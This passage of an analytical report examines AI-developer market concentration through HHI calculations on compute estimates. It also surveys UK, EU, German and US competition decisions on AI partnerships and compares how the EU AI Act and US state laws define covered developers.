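| Corporate groups | Nothing, because no two of the five have the same ultimate parent | 2,220 |
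| Corporate groups, with passive stakes weighted | Google gives Anthropic's profit a weight of 13.4% | 2,290 |
| Google and Anthropic as one company | Their shares are combined before squaring | 3,220 |
| Rented compute credited to its owners | OpenAI and Anthropic drop out, and four cloud companies join the list | 1,930, or 1,710 to 2,580 with other supplier splits |

The lower figure in the first row assumes that the two parts of Google DeepMind use equal compute. Epoch doesn't divide the lab's compute this way, but an even split lowers the figure the most.

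Grouping by corporate parent counts the compute of the parent's AI labs, not everything the parent runs. If Google's and Meta's whole operating fleets were counted instead, the score would be about 2,580, but that would include chips used to select advertisements and double-count the chips Google rents to Anthropic.

The stake in the third row dates from Anthropic's listing in November 2026, eleven months after the compute estimates. An analyst who needs the stake and the compute estimates to share a date should use Google's stake as of December 2025 instead.

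The rules are not equally plausible, so the average of the five rows would not be a useful estimate. Because Google's Anthropic stock has no votes, 3,220 is a stress test of what would happen if Google gained full control and full ownership.

### The assumptions behind the owners row

The last row needs to know who supplied each developer, and the public record is incomplete. The central figure of 1,930 assumes the following:

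- Google, Meta and SpaceX own all the compute that their labs use. This is nearly true, since Epoch AI estimates that Meta rented only about 91,000 H100-equivalents.
- OpenAI rents 60% of its compute from Microsoft, 20% from Oracle and 20% from CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI. Epoch AI names these three as the main suppliers but doesn't say how much each provides.
- Anthropic rents two-thirds from Amazon and one-third from Google. Epoch AI estimates that two Amazon sites gave Anthropic between 500,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, out of about 1.19 million in total, and Anthropic also rents other chips from both companies.

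Google then has 32% of the total, Microsoft 17%, Meta 16%, Amazon 13%, SpaceX 10%, and Oracle and CoreWeave 6% each.

The score depends heavily on these splits. It falls to 1,710 if OpenAI's three suppliers each provide a third of its compute and Google provides only 10% of Anthropic's. It rises to 2,580 if Microsoft provides all of OpenAI's compute and Google provides 55% of Anthropic's. Google's share could hardly be higher than 55%, because Amazon's own chips probably made up about 45% of Anthropic's compute. Crediting owners could therefore make the industry look more or less concentrated than the baseline, and the score could be above or below the US threshold of 1,800.

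OpenAI's split is especially hard to estimate for 2025. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI signed large contracts that year with Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon, Google and others as it moved away from Microsoft, but the chips covered by those contracts may not have been running by December.

The company that bills the developer may not own the chips either. Epoch AI notes that one customer, almost certainly Microsoft, accounted for 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Microsoft rents out some of the capacity it gets from companies like CoreWeave, so some of the compute OpenAI rents from Microsoft may belong to CoreWeave.

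Another attribution problem affects every row. Epoch's figure for Anthropic includes the compute that cloud companies use to run Claude for their customers, but its figure for OpenAI probably leaves out the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, which could be as much as 25% of OpenAI's own total. Adding that amount to OpenAI would raise the baseline to about 2,330, a bigger change than the one from Google's passive stake.

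### Carrying the data's uncertainty through

The five medians are also uncertain. Epoch AI produces each one with a Monte Carlo model, which draws many random values for the uncertain inputs and calculates the developer's compute for each set. The published 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results. An analyst can do the same for the HHI:

1. For each developer, take the median m and the ends of the interval, L and U. Set σ = ln(U/L)/3.29, because a 90% interval of a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide.
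2. Draw a random number z from a standard normal distribution and set the developer's compute to m × e^(σz). This is a lognormal distribution, which can't go below zero.
3. Convert the five results to shares and calculate the HHI under every rule.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and report the 5th and 95th percentiles for each rule.

With independent draws, the baseline HHI has a 90% interval of roughly 2,140 to 2,560. Its average is about 2,300, higher than the 2,220 calculated from the medians, because random errors usually make the five shares less equal.

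The lognormal shape is an approximation. It fits Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta well, but OpenAI's interval extends further below the median than above it. Epoch AI (2026) provides the intermediate quantities behind each estimate for download, which would allow a closer reconstruction.

Treating the errors as independent is a bigger assumption. If all five estimates were 20% too high, every share would be correct and the HHI would not change. Some of Epoch's inputs cause shared errors. Its assumption about the delay between selling and installing chips affects the figures for Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its estimates of Google's and Meta's Nvidia chips start from the same Nvidia total. Other errors may go in opposite directions. If Google rented more chips to Anthropic than Epoch estimates, Anthropic's figure may be too low and DeepMind's too high.

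| Assumption about the errors | Range of the baseline HHI |
| --- | --- |
| All five developers are at the same percentile of their intervals | 2,180 to 2,250 |
| Errors are independent | 2,140 to 2,560 |
| Any combination inside the five intervals is possible | 2,060 to 2,810 |

The first two rows are 90% ranges. The last row gives the lowest and highest scores that the intervals allow, but not which scores are likely. The highest score occurs when DeepMind is at the top of its interval and the other four are at the bottom of theirs.

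*Bounds on inequality with incomplete data* (2025) recommends this kind of caution for measures of inequality. When the data give only a range for each observation, they are consistent with a set of index values. Using the midpoint of each range gives a single value but adds an assumption the data can't confirm.

Correlated errors also affect how companies rank. Epoch AI warns that two companies' intervals can overlap even when their order is fairly certain. If both estimates depend on the same total number of Nvidia chips, an error in that total shifts both in the same direction, so the larger company may stay ahead.

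### Comparing data errors with rule changes

If the errors are independent, the baseline's 90% interval is about 420 points wide. Treating Google and Anthropic as one company adds 1,004 points at the medians, more than twice that width, and at least 418 points for any values inside Epoch's intervals. The question of control would therefore still matter even with better compute data.

The supplier splits used for the owners row span 870 points, also about twice the width of the interval. Learning what share of OpenAI's compute came from Microsoft would improve the owners figure more than a tighter estimate of OpenAI's total would.

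Google's passive stake adds only 67 points, which is small compared with the data errors. But the stake raises the score in every draw, so the overlap between the two ranges isn't evidence that its effect could be zero. To make this clear, the analyst should use the same random draws for both rules and report the difference between the two scores.

### A reporting checklist

A reader needs seven facts to reproduce or challenge a concentration score. The right-hand column fills them in for the version with passive stakes.

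| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Activity | Compute used for research, training and inference, in H100-equivalents |
| Denominator | The combined total of five US developers, not all AI compute |
| Date | Compute at the end of December 2025; Google's stake at the November 2026 listing |
| Control test | Power to appoint most of the board, then a majority of votes |
| Treatment of stakes | Google's 13.4% of Anthropic counts as passive; shared outside investors get no weight |
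| Attribution rule | Rented compute belongs to the developer that uses it |
| Unresolved entities | Chinese developers, Mistral and the labs at Microsoft and Amazon lack estimates; Anthropic has no single controller |

The analyst should also record which version of the data the score uses. Akimitsu stores the source and retrieval time with every observation and always uses the later edition of the mineral data when two disagree. Without such a record, a reader can't tell which of Epoch's two figures for SpaceXAI the analyst meant to use.

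A short statement of the result could read: "The HHI for five US developers, based on their use of AI compute at the end of 2025, is about 2,290 if Google's stake in Anthropic is counted as passive. It would be 3,220 if Google and Anthropic were treated as one company. Assuming independent errors in the compute estimates, the version without stakes has a 90% range of about 2,140 to 2,560. These figures exclude Chinese developers."

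### A misleading headline

Consider this invented headline: "Five tech giants control 71% of frontier AI."

The percentage comes from Epoch AI's estimate of the chips that five hyperscalers own, but the headline presents it as control of the most advanced models. Only two of those owners, Google and Meta, are also among Epoch's five leading developers.

The share of AI compute a company owns can differ widely from the share it uses. Google owned about 25% of the world's AI compute, but its DeepMind lab used about 8% of the world total.

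A correct headline would be "Five US companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, including chips they rent to OpenAI and Anthropic."

### When to use a map of dependencies

An index works best when the listed companies compete with one another and the disputed link is ownership. It works badly when the main link is between a supplier and a customer, as with Amazon and Anthropic, because the modified HHI leaves that link out and crediting rented compute to its owner removes the customer from the list.

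A table or diagram of dependencies is more useful in such cases and can show all of a company's roles at once. The table below covers some of Anthropic's suppliers. For the last column, Cape Fear Advisors divided the yearly value of each commitment by the supplier's revenue.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Supplier's other roles | Yearly commitment relative to supplier's revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
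| Google | At least $121.3 billion through July 2033 | Competitor, reseller, 13.4% shareholder | 4.1% |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion through April 2036 | Competitor, reseller, 14.6% shareholder | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Reseller, 0.09% shareholder, large shareholder in OpenAI | 2.1% |
| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029; either side can cancel | Competitor | 63% |
| Akamai | About $11.6 billion over seven years | None known | 39% |

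Unlike an HHI, the last column shows which suppliers would find it costly to lose Anthropic. Google could probably absorb the loss, while Anthropic would struggle to replace Google's capacity quickly. SpaceX has the right to cancel, but it would lose income equal to well over half its revenue, so it has a strong reason not to.

An analyst can draw the map with an arrow from each supplier to its customer, labelled with the amount, the end date and any right to cancel. Ownership needs a separate line because a company can sell its shares and remain a supplier. A prospectus's list of related parties is not a reliable way to find these links. Cape Fear Advisors point out that Anthropic's list depends on voting stock, so it leaves out Amazon and Google.

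The map also needs a date. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which Epoch AI puts at about 280,000 H100-equivalents. That is almost a quarter of the compute Anthropic was using five months earlier. SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google for $920 million a month from October. A map for late 2026 therefore has arrows from SpaceX to two of its competitors, Anthropic and Google, and another from Google to Anthropic.

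## What competition authorities decided about these links

Competition authorities can order companies to hand over contracts and internal messages that outside analysts never see. Several have used this power on well-known AI deals, but few of their decisions settle which companies count as one. An authority first has to decide whether a deal is a merger it has the power to review, and then whether the merger harms competition. Most of the AI cases ended at the first step, some only because the developer had too few local customers.

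### The legal tests

| Place | Link that counts as a merger | Size of deal that qualifies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK | Material influence or more | In 2024, UK turnover above £70 million for the target, or a combined share of at least 25% of some product or service, increased by the deal |
| EU | Decisive influence on a lasting basis | Combined world turnover above €5 billion and EU turnover above €250 million for each of two companies, or a second set of lower limits |
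| Germany | Material competitive influence, control, or 25% of the shares | Turnover limits, or a price above €400 million and substantial operations in Germany |
| US | Any purchase of stock or assets that may substantially lessen competition | No minimum for a challenge; companies must usually notify deals above about $134 million in 2026 |

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recognises three levels of control. Material influence, the lowest, is the ability to affect a company's policy in the market. De facto control is the ability to determine that policy, and a controlling interest normally means a majority of the votes. A move from one level to a higher one counts as a new merger. Under the CMA's guidance, more than 25% of the votes will probably give material influence. A smaller stake, a board seat, a loan or a supply contract can also be enough.

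The EU test for control is decisive influence, which is the power to impose or block a company's strategic decisions, such as its budget or its choice of senior managers. An investor can therefore have material influence, the UK test, without having control under EU rules. The German test is closer to the UK test.

US merger law can apply to a deal even if control doesn't change. But companies don't have to report purchases of non-voting stock to the antitrust agencies, and they usually don't have to report a non-exclusive licence combined with job offers. The agencies can still investigate such deals, though they may have to learn about them from the press.

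The size thresholds spare authorities from reviewing trivial deals, but they work poorly for AI developers because an investor can pay billions for part of a company with hardly any local sales. In January 2025 the UK raised its turnover threshold to £100 million and added a test that companies can meet without selling competing products. One company must supply at least 33% of some product or service in the UK and have UK turnover above £350 million, while the other needs only some connection to the country.

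### Nine outcomes

In April 2024, the CMA published a map of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The map, now a historical record, showed which companies had deals with each other but not how much influence each deal gave. The CMA's decisions on five deals, together with four German and EU outcomes, provide more information about influence but cover only a small part of that network.

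| Deal and authority | Question | Finding on influence | Why the case ended | What it does not show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and Mistral, UK | Material influence? | None | No merger | The effect of any later deal |
| Google and Anthropic, UK | Material influence? | None | No merger | The effect of the much larger deals since |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, UK | A rise to de facto control? | Material influence since 2019, but no control | No new merger, and too late to review 2019 | That OpenAI was independent |
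| Microsoft and OpenAI, Germany | A merger that required notification? | Material competitive influence by 2021 | Too little German business at the time, and no later increase in influence | That OpenAI was independent |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, EU | Lasting control? | No control | No merger | That Microsoft lacked influence |
| Amazon and Anthropic, UK | Material influence, and a large enough deal? | Not decided | Below both size limits | Anything about influence |
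| Microsoft and Inflection, EU | A merger the Commission could review? | A merger | Below the size limits | Whether it harmed competition |
| Microsoft and Inflection, Germany | A merger the authority could review? | A merger | Too little German business | Whether it harmed competition |
| Microsoft and Inflection, UK | A merger, and a harmful one? | A merger | Cleared | That Inflection stayed a rival developer |

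### No influence: Mistral and Google's stake in Anthropic

Microsoft's 2024 deal with Mistral was the easiest case. Microsoft had bought €15 million of bonds that could convert into a stake of less than 1% in Mistral, with no special voting rights and no board seat.

According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), a cloud company can gain material influence over a developer through their contracts if the developer depends on it so heavily that the cloud company can affect the developer's commercial policy. Exclusive supply or limits on how the developer sells its technology would suggest such influence. Microsoft supplied only a modest part of Mistral's computing, and Mistral also sold its models through other platforms, including Amazon's.

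The CMA reached the same result for Google and Anthropic in November 2024. Its *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) notes that Google's shares had no votes and that Google could not appoint a director. Google had a right to advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. Anthropic also bought computing from Amazon and seemed to have arranged its contracts to avoid depending on one supplier.

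The CMA also read many of Google's and Anthropic's internal documents. The companies were in close contact, mostly about technical matters, but the CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests. This makes the decision the best public evidence that the two were separate in 2024.

The evidence is now out of date, however, because Google's investment in Anthropic and Anthropic's spending commitment to Google have each grown more than tenfold since then. A new review might well reach the same conclusion, since Anthropic still has several suppliers and Google still has no votes, but it would have to examine a very different set of contracts.

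Google's advisory rights came from a side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of them in April 2024, and only because it was investigating Amazon's investment in Anthropic. An analyst who relies on announcements should assume that other minority investors have unpublished rights too.

### Influence but no new control: Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA opened its inquiry in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and took him back within days. Microsoft had supported his return, and the CMA wanted to know whether Microsoft had gained de facto control of OpenAI. During the inquiry, Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019.

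The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) contains evidence on both sides. Microsoft temporarily hired Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and the CMA thought he might not have returned to OpenAI without this support. Microsoft could also pressure OpenAI through its control over computing supply. In early 2023, OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with one of Microsoft's software competitors, and the project did not go ahead. The reason is unclear because the published version omits much of the surrounding detail.

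The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI, but that Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's commercial policy. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice before OpenAI announced Altman's dismissal, and most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to resign if he did not return. OpenAI later raised money from other investors and made a deal with Apple. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing.

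The influence Microsoft gained over OpenAI in 2019 could have counted as a merger in its own right. The CMA did not investigate it then because the industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. The law normally gives the CMA four months from when a completed deal becomes public. By 2025 that deadline had long passed, so the case ended even though Microsoft's influence was strong. The CMA added that its decision "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise".

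The timing of the CMA's decision may also have affected its finding on control. The CMA gave particular weight to changes that made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft announced the most important of these more than thirteen months into the inquiry. The case for de facto control would have been stronger a few months earlier.

OpenAI's account also changed. It first told the CMA that Microsoft could not exercise even material influence. In September 2024 it described levers that Microsoft had over five critical inputs, most of which the CMA redacted. By then, OpenAI was planning a restructuring in which Microsoft had a large stake, so it had a reason to emphasise Microsoft's power. Its earlier denial could have been just as self-interested. A developer's statements about its own independence are therefore weak evidence.

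Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had already reached a similar position in November 2023. Its *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* dates Microsoft's material competitive influence to 2019, or 2021 at the latest. OpenAI did not have substantial operations in Germany until 2023. By then Microsoft already had this influence, and the authority found that it had not increased.

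In both countries, Microsoft gained influence over OpenAI before OpenAI had many local customers, and still had that influence after those customers arrived. Any early investor in an AI developer could escape review in the same way.

The European Commission could examine harm to competition only if it first found "a change of control on a lasting basis", a spokesperson told Fortune (2024). In June 2024 the competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, said that Microsoft had not gained such control, Malay Mail (2024) reported. The British, German and EU findings are compatible because the Commission's test requires a higher level of control.

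Vestager also said the Commission would look at whether exclusivity clauses in the contract harmed competitors, according to The Decoder. The Bundeskartellamt said general competition rules still applied to the partnership because the law did not regard the two companies as affiliated. Those rules cover agreements between separate companies, so a contract can still be challenged under them even if an authority finds no merger.

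### Below the threshold: Amazon and Anthropic

The CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Amazon had invested $4 billion through convertible notes, had become Anthropic's main cloud provider and had the right to advise its managers on significant business issues. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) accepts that such rights and contracts can contribute to material influence. But the CMA could continue only if Anthropic's UK turnover exceeded £70 million or the two companies together supplied at least 25% of a product or service, and it found that neither condition was met.

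The case would have ended the same way even if Amazon had been dictating Anthropic's strategy, so analysts should not treat the outcome as evidence about the companies' relationship.

Anthropic would almost certainly meet the UK's £100 million turnover threshold now, because even 1% of its annualised revenue would be several times that amount. The CMA would still need a recent deal that gave Amazon influence over Anthropic or increased it.

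### A merger without a purchase: Inflection

All three authorities considered Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection a merger, although Microsoft had not bought the company. The European Commission (2024) concluded that the staff and the licence were enough to transfer Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots to Microsoft.

The Inflection deal was too small for the European Commission to review on its own authority. The Commission invited member states to refer it under Article 22 of the EU merger rules, which allows referrals of smaller deals, and seven did. The Court of Justice of the European Union then ruled in a different case that the Commission could not accept referrals from countries that lacked the power to review the deal themselves (*Illumina-Grail merger*, 2024). All seven withdrew their requests. The Dutch authority, ACM, said the Inflection deal fell below its review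 thresholds and that it had no power to examine smaller deals.

Germany came closer to a review, because Microsoft had paid more than €400 million. But according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few users in Germany for its operations there to count as substantial.

Only the UK went on to assess whether the deal harmed competition. Microsoft argued that it had only hired people who chose to resign, that no job offer depended on anyone else accepting, and that Inflection still owned Pi and its technology. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) rejects this argument. UK merger law covers the acquisition of a business activity, which need not be a legal entity. Microsoft had gained a team with shared knowledge and established projects, which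 was worth more than the same people hired separately. The CMA thought the team and its knowledge would have counted as a business activity even without the licence.

To show that the deal was large enough to review, the CMA counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's because of Microsoft's material influence over OpenAI. Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection together received 60% to 70% of UK visits to a selection of chatbot websites in February 2024, with Inflection contributing no more than 5%. ChatGPT presumably accounted for most of those visits. Without OpenAI, the combined share might not have reached the required 25%, and Inflection had failed the turnover test. The CMA may therefore have had the power to review the Inflection deal only because of its view of Microsoft's disputed link to OpenAI.

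The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. Its chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of visits and had struggled to keep its users. Other developers saw little threat in its focus on emotional intelligence. The clearance is a judgement about how much competition the UK lost, and it supports crediting Inflection's model-building team to Microsoft from March 2024.

### How each test would group developers

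The British and German tests would have grouped Microsoft with OpenAI at the end of 2023, but the EU test would not have. Grouping them nearly doubles their contribution to the HHI, based on Korinek and Vipra's market shares for that date. Microsoft has since loosened the partnership, so an analyst would need to check the new terms before applying either grouping to 2026.

Google and Anthropic count as separate companies under the UK finding that Google lacks material influence over Anthropic. They would almost certainly have counted as separate under the EU test too, since it requires decisive influence, which is a higher bar. This supports the 2,220 baseline for the five leading US developers, although the compute estimates date from a year after the decision. Whether Amazon and Anthropic count as separate under the UK test is unknown.

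Material influence is also an awkward rule for grouping companies, because several companies can have it over the same developer. If Google and Amazon both had it over Anthropic, merging every linked pair would put all three in one group, even though neither Google nor Amazon has influence over the other. Decisive influence causes this problem less often, because a company usually has one controller. An analyst using the UK test should therefore record each pair separately instead of merging them automatically.

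The test in US law is how a purchase affects competition, and there is no rule for grouping companies. This is closer to the modified HHI than to a list of corporate groups. A small stake can matter under US law even if the list counts the companies separately.

An analyst who cites a closed case should record the level of control the authority looked for, what it found, the date and why the case ended. If the authority relied on internal documents to decide that one company had no influence over the other, that is fairly good evidence that they were independent at the time. A finding that one company had influence over the other but had not gained new control is evidence of a link.

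### The case for restraint and the critics' case

The authorities had legal reasons to stop, because legislators decide which deals they can review. The EU court's ruling protected companies' ability to know in advance which authority could examine a deal. Critics had called the Commission's use of referrals regulatory overreach, according to The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024). The Commission had defended the referrals as a way to catch killer acquisitions, in which a large company buys a startup to shut it down.

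Partnerships can also help competition. The CMA accepts that they can give developers scarce computing power and bring their models to market faster. *Comments to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority on Microsoft's Partnership* (2023), from the US think tank ITIF, makes a broader case for restraint, arguing that Microsoft and OpenAI had separate management and remained distinct companies. Later evidence supports the point about management. But ITIF's conclusion that the two were legally distinct is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's acknowledgement that it had material influence over OpenAI, which is enough for a merger under UK law.

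Some critics thought political pressure might have guided the OpenAI decision, as TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports. The British government had been urging regulators to focus on economic growth, and in January 2025 it replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's UK business. Politics is not needed to explain the result, because the German authority, which was under no such pressure from London, had already found early influence and no later increase. Political pressure could still have affected a close judgement about de facto control, and the redactions prevent outsiders from checking.

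Other observers thought the CMA had intervened too readily. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* calls it surprising that the CMA seriously considered a review over a potential stake below 1%. Microsoft had to supply a briefing paper, answers to two inquiry letters and a further submission before the CMA dropped the matter.

The more serious weakness is in the rules. When Microsoft gained its influence over OpenAI, OpenAI had few local sales, so the size limits and the CMA's priorities made a review less likely, and later, once OpenAI had grown, the time limit did. The UK's new test should help with the first problem if the investor is already large in Britain, but it doesn't extend the time limit.

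### Open cases

US agencies have been looking at licence-and-hire deals since 2024. The FTC reportedly examined Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Amazon's with Adept, and the Justice Department reportedly examined Google's with Character.AI. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency would look at whether companies were using such deals to avoid merger review. The Justice Department's investigation of Nvidia and Groq raises the same issue. To challenge the deal, the department would have to show that a non-exclusive licence and a round of hiring amounted to buying assets, and that the result harmed competition. The British and German reasoning on Inflection supports the first point but does not bind a US court.

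After a US judge found in 2024 that Google had illegally monopolised internet search, the Justice Department proposed making it sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would reduce its own value and make it harder to raise money. The department dropped the proposal in March 2025, citing the risk of unintended consequences, and asked instead for advance notice of future AI investments. The remedies that Judge Amit Mehta ordered that September did not require Google to sell its Anthropic stake, but they barred exclusive contracts for distributing Google's Gemini app.

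Nvidia's purchase of the model-hosting site Hugging Face counts as a merger under every test described here because it covers the whole company, so a review would depend on size and harm. Hugging Face is not a frontier developer, so the purchase would barely raise an HHI of developers. The concern would be that Nvidia could favour its own Nemotron models or its own chips on a site that its competitors also need. Researchers who use Hugging Face's download counts to measure market share would also be getting their data from a company whose own models they are measuring.

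The next important ruling is due on 16 December 2026, when the EU's General Court decides whether the European Commission had the right to review Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides AI chips among many tasks. The deal fell below the normal thresholds for merger review in both Italy and the EU. Italy used a special power to examine smaller deals and referred this one to the Commission, which approved it in December 2024, but Nvidia is challenging the referral-based review.

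If Nvidia wins, the Commission will find it harder to examine purchases of AI companies with little revenue. If it loses, countries with powers like Italy's can keep referring such purchases, and a future deal like Inflection's could get the EU review that Inflection's avoided. According to the European Commission, the General Court has already confirmed that the Commission can also, in principle, accept referrals from Luxembourg, which has no merger control system of its own.

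## Which company a frontier AI law reaches

Competition authorities judge links between companies one deal at a time. An AI safety law instead needs a definition written in advance, because a developer has to know before it starts training whether it will have duties. The definition determines the oversight target, which is the entity that has those duties.

### Four definitions

The EU AI Act imposes duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. A provider develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies this definition. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but only the Commission enforces these duties.

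Three US states base the reach of their frontier AI laws on the computation used to train a model. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to a "frontier developer", a person or company that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and places extra duties on a "large frontier developer". The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, use most of the same wording.

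| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | The provider that puts the model on the EU market | Whoever "has trained" or begun training the model and has used, or plans to use, enough compute | Same as California | Whoever "trains" or begins training the model |
| Compute threshold | Above 10²³ operations as a guide to what counts as general-purpose; above 10²⁵ for presumed systemic risk | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
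| Revenue threshold for extra duties | None | Over $500 million in the previous calendar year | Same | Same |
| Are affiliates' revenues added? | No revenue test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models used only inside the company | Only if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Owner disclosure January 2027; safety frameworks and audits January 2028 |

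New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the State Legislature, so only the EU and California rules applied in early December 2026. The European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine providers since 2 August (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

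The EU's systemic-risk threshold is a tenth of the states' and has no revenue test. A start-up with almost no sales that trains a model using 2 × 10²⁵ operations and releases it in Europe must notify the Commission, assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. It would have no duties for that model under the three state laws.

The 10²⁵ threshold creates only a presumption. A provider can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if the model has an equivalent impact. The state thresholds don't allow either exception.

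The state laws cover more of what happens before release than the EU rules do. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training, even if it never sells the model, and a large frontier developer must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Under the EU guidelines, a provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends, but a model that only helps its developer's own researchers may never count as being on the market.

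### When a parent's sales count

In all three states, an affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, either directly or through other companies. The table applies this rule to a hypothetical lab with $60 million in annual sales and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Who owns the lab | Revenue counted | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
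| Many small investors | $60 million | Frontier developer |
| A group with $3 billion in other sales | $3.06 billion | Large frontier developer |
| Many investors, including a company with $700 billion in sales that holds 14% without votes | $60 million | Frontier developer |
| The same, but that company also appoints most of the board | About $700 billion | Large frontier developer |
| A founder who also controls another company with $800 million in sales | $860 million | Large frontier developer |

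The rule adds all of an affiliate's revenue and none of a passive investor's, whereas the modified HHI gives even a passive stake some weight. Counting revenue in proportion to ownership would work badly here, because the investor with $700 billion in sales would push the lab over the threshold with a stake of just 0.07%. Almost any start-up backed by a large technology company would then count as large.

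The last row includes links that a normal list of corporate groups would miss, because such a list traces control only up to the highest organisation. New York and Illinois define "person" to include individuals, so two companies controlled by the same founder can be affiliates without a common parent. SpaceX and xAI may have been affiliates in this way before SpaceX bought xAI.

None of the three laws defines control. Tests based on votes, board rights or accounts can produce different results, so it would be hard to say whether an investor with a large minority stake and several vetoes has control. The leading independent developers exceed the revenue threshold however control is defined. Judging by its reported cloud fees, Anthropic earned roughly $4.6 billion in 2025, about nine times the threshold. The founders' company and the Long-Term Benefit Trust may both count as its affiliates,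 but they presumably have no sales to add.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and the main penalty clause in each law covers only them. A small lab can count as large if its parent has enough sales, which exposes the lab to fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, and up to $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois.

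Near the revenue threshold, whether a developer counts as large can depend on how it records sales. If customers pay $520 million for its models, all through cloud marketplaces that keep 16%, the developer is large if it records the full price but not if it records only the $437 million it receives. The laws use the term "gross revenues" but don't specify how to treat sales through resellers.

In the EU, a parent's sales could instead affect the size of a fine. The AI Act sets the maximum at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it isn't yet clear whether the provider's turnover can include its parent's. A provider with €60 million in turnover would face a maximum of €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €1.8 million. If its group had a turnover of €3 billion and the Commission could count all of it, the maximum would be €90 million.

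EU law uses links between companies to decide who supervises an AI product. Amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 make the AI Office the only supervisor when one provider or a group of linked providers develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). Otherwise, the amendments mainly postponed and eased parts of the Act, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

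### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many companies fine-tune a model that someone else trained. The AI Act doesn't specify when this makes them providers, so the Commission's guidelines count them as providers only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, this means using more than one third of the compute that trained the original.

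The threshold is relative because the compute needed for a given modification grows with the size of the model. Under a fixed threshold, someone could change a small model completely without becoming a provider, while a modest change to a very large model might exceed the threshold. The European Commission also argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification large enough to cross the threshold will change the model's risks.

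One third of the original compute is one quarter of the combined total, so this test is easier to meet than a rule that counts a second developer only if it did half of the training. Most fine-tuning still uses far less than a third of the original compute. If each of Perplexity's prompts for R1 1776 involved 10,000 tokens, Perplexity trained on only about 0.003% as many tokens as DeepSeek used to train the base model.

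The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that modify a model become providers only in exceptional cases. According to the guidelines, few modifications currently meet the test, but more are expected to as companies spend more compute on modifying models.

If the modifier doesn't know how much compute trained the original and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk falls to one third of 10²⁵ operations. Suppose the original used 10²⁷ operations. A modifier that knows this becomes a provider if it uses more than 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations, but one that can't work it out becomes a provider above 3.3 × 10²⁴, a hundredth as much. An original developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore create duties for customers that modify its model.

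The guidelines treat control over a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as an important factor in deciding who modified the model. If a customer sends its data to the original developer and pays it to fine-tune the model, but never receives the weights, the original developer may count as the modifier.

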